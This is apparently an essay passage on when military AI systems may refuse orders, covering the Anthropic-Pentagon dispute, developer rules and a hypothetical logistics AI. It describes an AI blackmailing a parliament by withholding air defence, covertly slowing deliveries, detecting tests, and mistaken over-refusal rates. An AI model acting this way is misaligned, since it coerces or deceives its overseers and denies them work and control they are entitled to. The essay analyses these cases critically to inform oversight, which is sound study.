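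Resignation has almost no equivalent for a model. Officers who resign show their sincerity by giving up careers and pensions, but a model loses nothing by refusing, and its operator can start another copy a second later. A model's refusal is therefore poor evidence of sincerity, though it is also harmless if a replacement is available. A company can do something closer to resigning. Anthropic estimated in court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had refused after hearing Hegseth describe much of this punishment, which suggests that it was not bluffing but does not show that it was right. Its offer to help with a transition is better evidence that it was not trying to exploit the department's dependence.

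### What developers tell their models about refusal

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, setting out the values and conduct it wants from the model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, Claude can act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse harmful requests, even from Anthropic. In the constitution, Anthropic warns that refusals can themselves be unsafe if Claude uses them as leverage for wider influence. It wants Claude's objections to aim at not taking part rather than steering the outcome, and it rules out deception, sabotage and secretly doing poor work.

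OpenAI also does not want its models to bargain. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the equivalent document, told them not to adopt goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or enforcing laws and morals on other people. If they leave part of a task undone, they are supposed to be open about it.

These rules draw nearly the same line between refusal and leverage as the one for soldiers, but they let a model refuse more than military law lets a soldier refuse. An American soldier can safely refuse only unlawful orders, while Anthropic lets Claude decline legal tasks that it judges seriously wrong. This is reasonable for a public chatbot, whose users can go elsewhere. In a military system, it would move some decisions from ministers to a model, and indirectly to the company that trained it.

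Having private companies write rules of conduct for part of an army is also uncomfortable. According to a comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), the dispute over Claude is a sign that AI needs "effective normative backstops", and interest in international human rights standards for AI is growing. Such standards would give refusals a more public basis, but they would not settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because governments also disagree about autonomous weapons.

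Ministers should not assume that a company's published rules describe the system they have bought. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The version of Claude made for national security users had only some of the commercial version's safeguards. Models also break their developers' rules in tests, sometimes secretly.

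### Refusal or veto

"AI-Enabled Coups", by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes the best case for military AI that can refuse. People seizing power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers, clerks and railwaymen, who could refuse. In Berlin in 1920 and Algiers in 1961, enough of them did so that the coups failed. If AI takes over their work, a small group could stage a coup with little human help. The paper therefore recommends that AI systems refuse to assist coups and that governments prevent any single official from controlling the most powerful systems. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its constitution, where it compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

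*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general rule that AI agents should be designed to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. It calls agents that would obey such orders "AI henchmen". The threat of prison restrains human subordinates, but nobody can imprison a model, so it has to be designed to follow the law.

Critics can answer that any power to refuse is a power to veto. Laws need interpreting, and when a machine refuses an order, its interpretation prevails over the minister's. An enemy might trick a system into treating lawful orders as crimes. The company that writes the training instructions could also extend the list of forbidden acts a little each year, until it had a say in ordinary policy. And a usurper with access to the model might train the refusals out of it, so that they would restrain only governments that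 respect the rules.

Mistaken refusals are a serious worry because unlawful orders are rare. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is plainly unlawful, and that a system refuses 95 per cent of such orders but also 1 per cent of lawful ones. In 10,000 orders, it will refuse about 100 lawful ones and, on average, about one unlawful one, so about 99 per cent of its refusals will be mistakes. If developers instead make it refuse only in the clearest cases, it might refuse 60 per cent of the plainly unlawful orders and only one lawful order in 100,000, so about six in seven refusals would be correct. This supports holding a military system to the soldiers' standard of refusing only plainly unlawful orders.

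A narrow refusal is also not a veto if the government can carry out the act in another way. A minister who thinks the refusal rests on a legal error can ask a military lawyer, then give the task to people or to another system. There may be no time for this in air defence, but orders to shoot down missiles are hardly ever plainly unlawful, and an order to arrest parliament can usually wait for a second opinion. However, a president planning a coup would choose an obliging lawyer, so someone independent of the president should also be told about the refusal, even if that person cannot overrule the order.

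The objection about usurpers is harder to answer. Technical controls that require several people to approve any retraining would help, as would records that outsiders can inspect, but neither would stop a government that controlled all of those people. Even that government would need time and some willing engineers to remove the system's refusals, an obstacle it wouldn't face with a system that obeyed every order.

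This defence of refusal gives Anthropic only limited support in its dispute with the Pentagon. A system that refused only unlawful orders would, in principle, satisfy a contract for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic wanted to exclude some uses that might be lawful. Its claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing was technical advice of the kind Feaver expects from experts. Its objection to mass surveillance was mostly a value judgement. A private company may refuse to sell on either ground, but the case for law-following AI does not show that a model already in military service should refuse lawful orders on those grounds.

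*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, raises the opposite danger, arguing that the ruling turned a defence against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive tool for buying technology. CCIA is not neutral, because its members sell to governments. Still, if a government can treat every disclosed limit as a security threat, suppliers will have a reason to hide or abandon their limits. Ministers would then lose the honest notice they need to plan around a refusal.

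### One logistics system in four cases

Imagine an army that uses one AI system to schedule its fuel, ammunition and transport, including supplies for its air defence batteries.

| What the system does | Demand | Sanction | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to plan an attack on peaceful protesters | None | None | Conscientious refusal |
| Offers to resume supplying air defence if parliament withdraws a law | Withdraw the law | No air defence | Blackmail |
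| Slows deliveries without saying so | None | None announced | Sabotage, which has no clear place among Finer's levels |
| Accurately predicts that it will fail to supply the front | None | None | Warning, if it is doing all it can |

In the case of the protesters, the system should say what it will not plan and why, and continue its other work. This denies the government nothing it was entitled to. If the system also stopped sending food to the barracks until the general resigned, it would be using a justified refusal as leverage. Whether the system should refuse depends on how plainly criminal the order is. If the order were only to move troops to a building near the protest, the system should plan the move and report any concern, because protecting buildings is usually lawful.

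The air defence case would be blackmail even if the law were terrible. Calling the proposal an offer doesn't change this, because the government was already entitled to the supplies. Ministers should put the batteries under manual control before discussing the law, then find out where the condition came from. If the developer trained it into the system, the company is trying to coerce parliament through its product. If an officer wrote it into the system's instructions, the officer is making an ordinary military threat through a machine. If nobody intended it, there is no one to punish, but the system is just as dangerous and its other copies may do the same.

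The slow deliveries resemble the obstruction in Senegal and Brazil, but investigators can test a machine more easily than an army. They might give the system the same loads and roads twice, once as flood relief and once as part of the disputed operation. If it repeatedly schedules 24 hours for flood relief and 30 for the operation, with no military reason for the difference, it is probably deliberately slowing the deliveries. Equal times would be less conclusive, since the system might have detected the test.

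A nervous government is most likely to make a mistake when a system predicts failure. Suppose the forward units burn 400 tonnes of fuel a day, the system can deliver 300, and the units have 900 in reserve. The reserve shrinks by 100 tonnes a day and will run out in nine days. A minister who hears this just before an offensive may feel trapped, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and removing the system for insubordination would not fix the shortage.

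An accurate prediction can still conceal a threat, as it could have in General Song's case. If the trucks could deliver 350 tonnes a day, the reserve would last 18 days, and the system's own schedule would account for the difference. Ministers should therefore have a second planner, human or machine, work out how much the trucks can carry. If they can carry 350 tonnes a day, ministers should ask why the system is sending less. There may be a legitimate reason, such as a bridge that the second planner missed.
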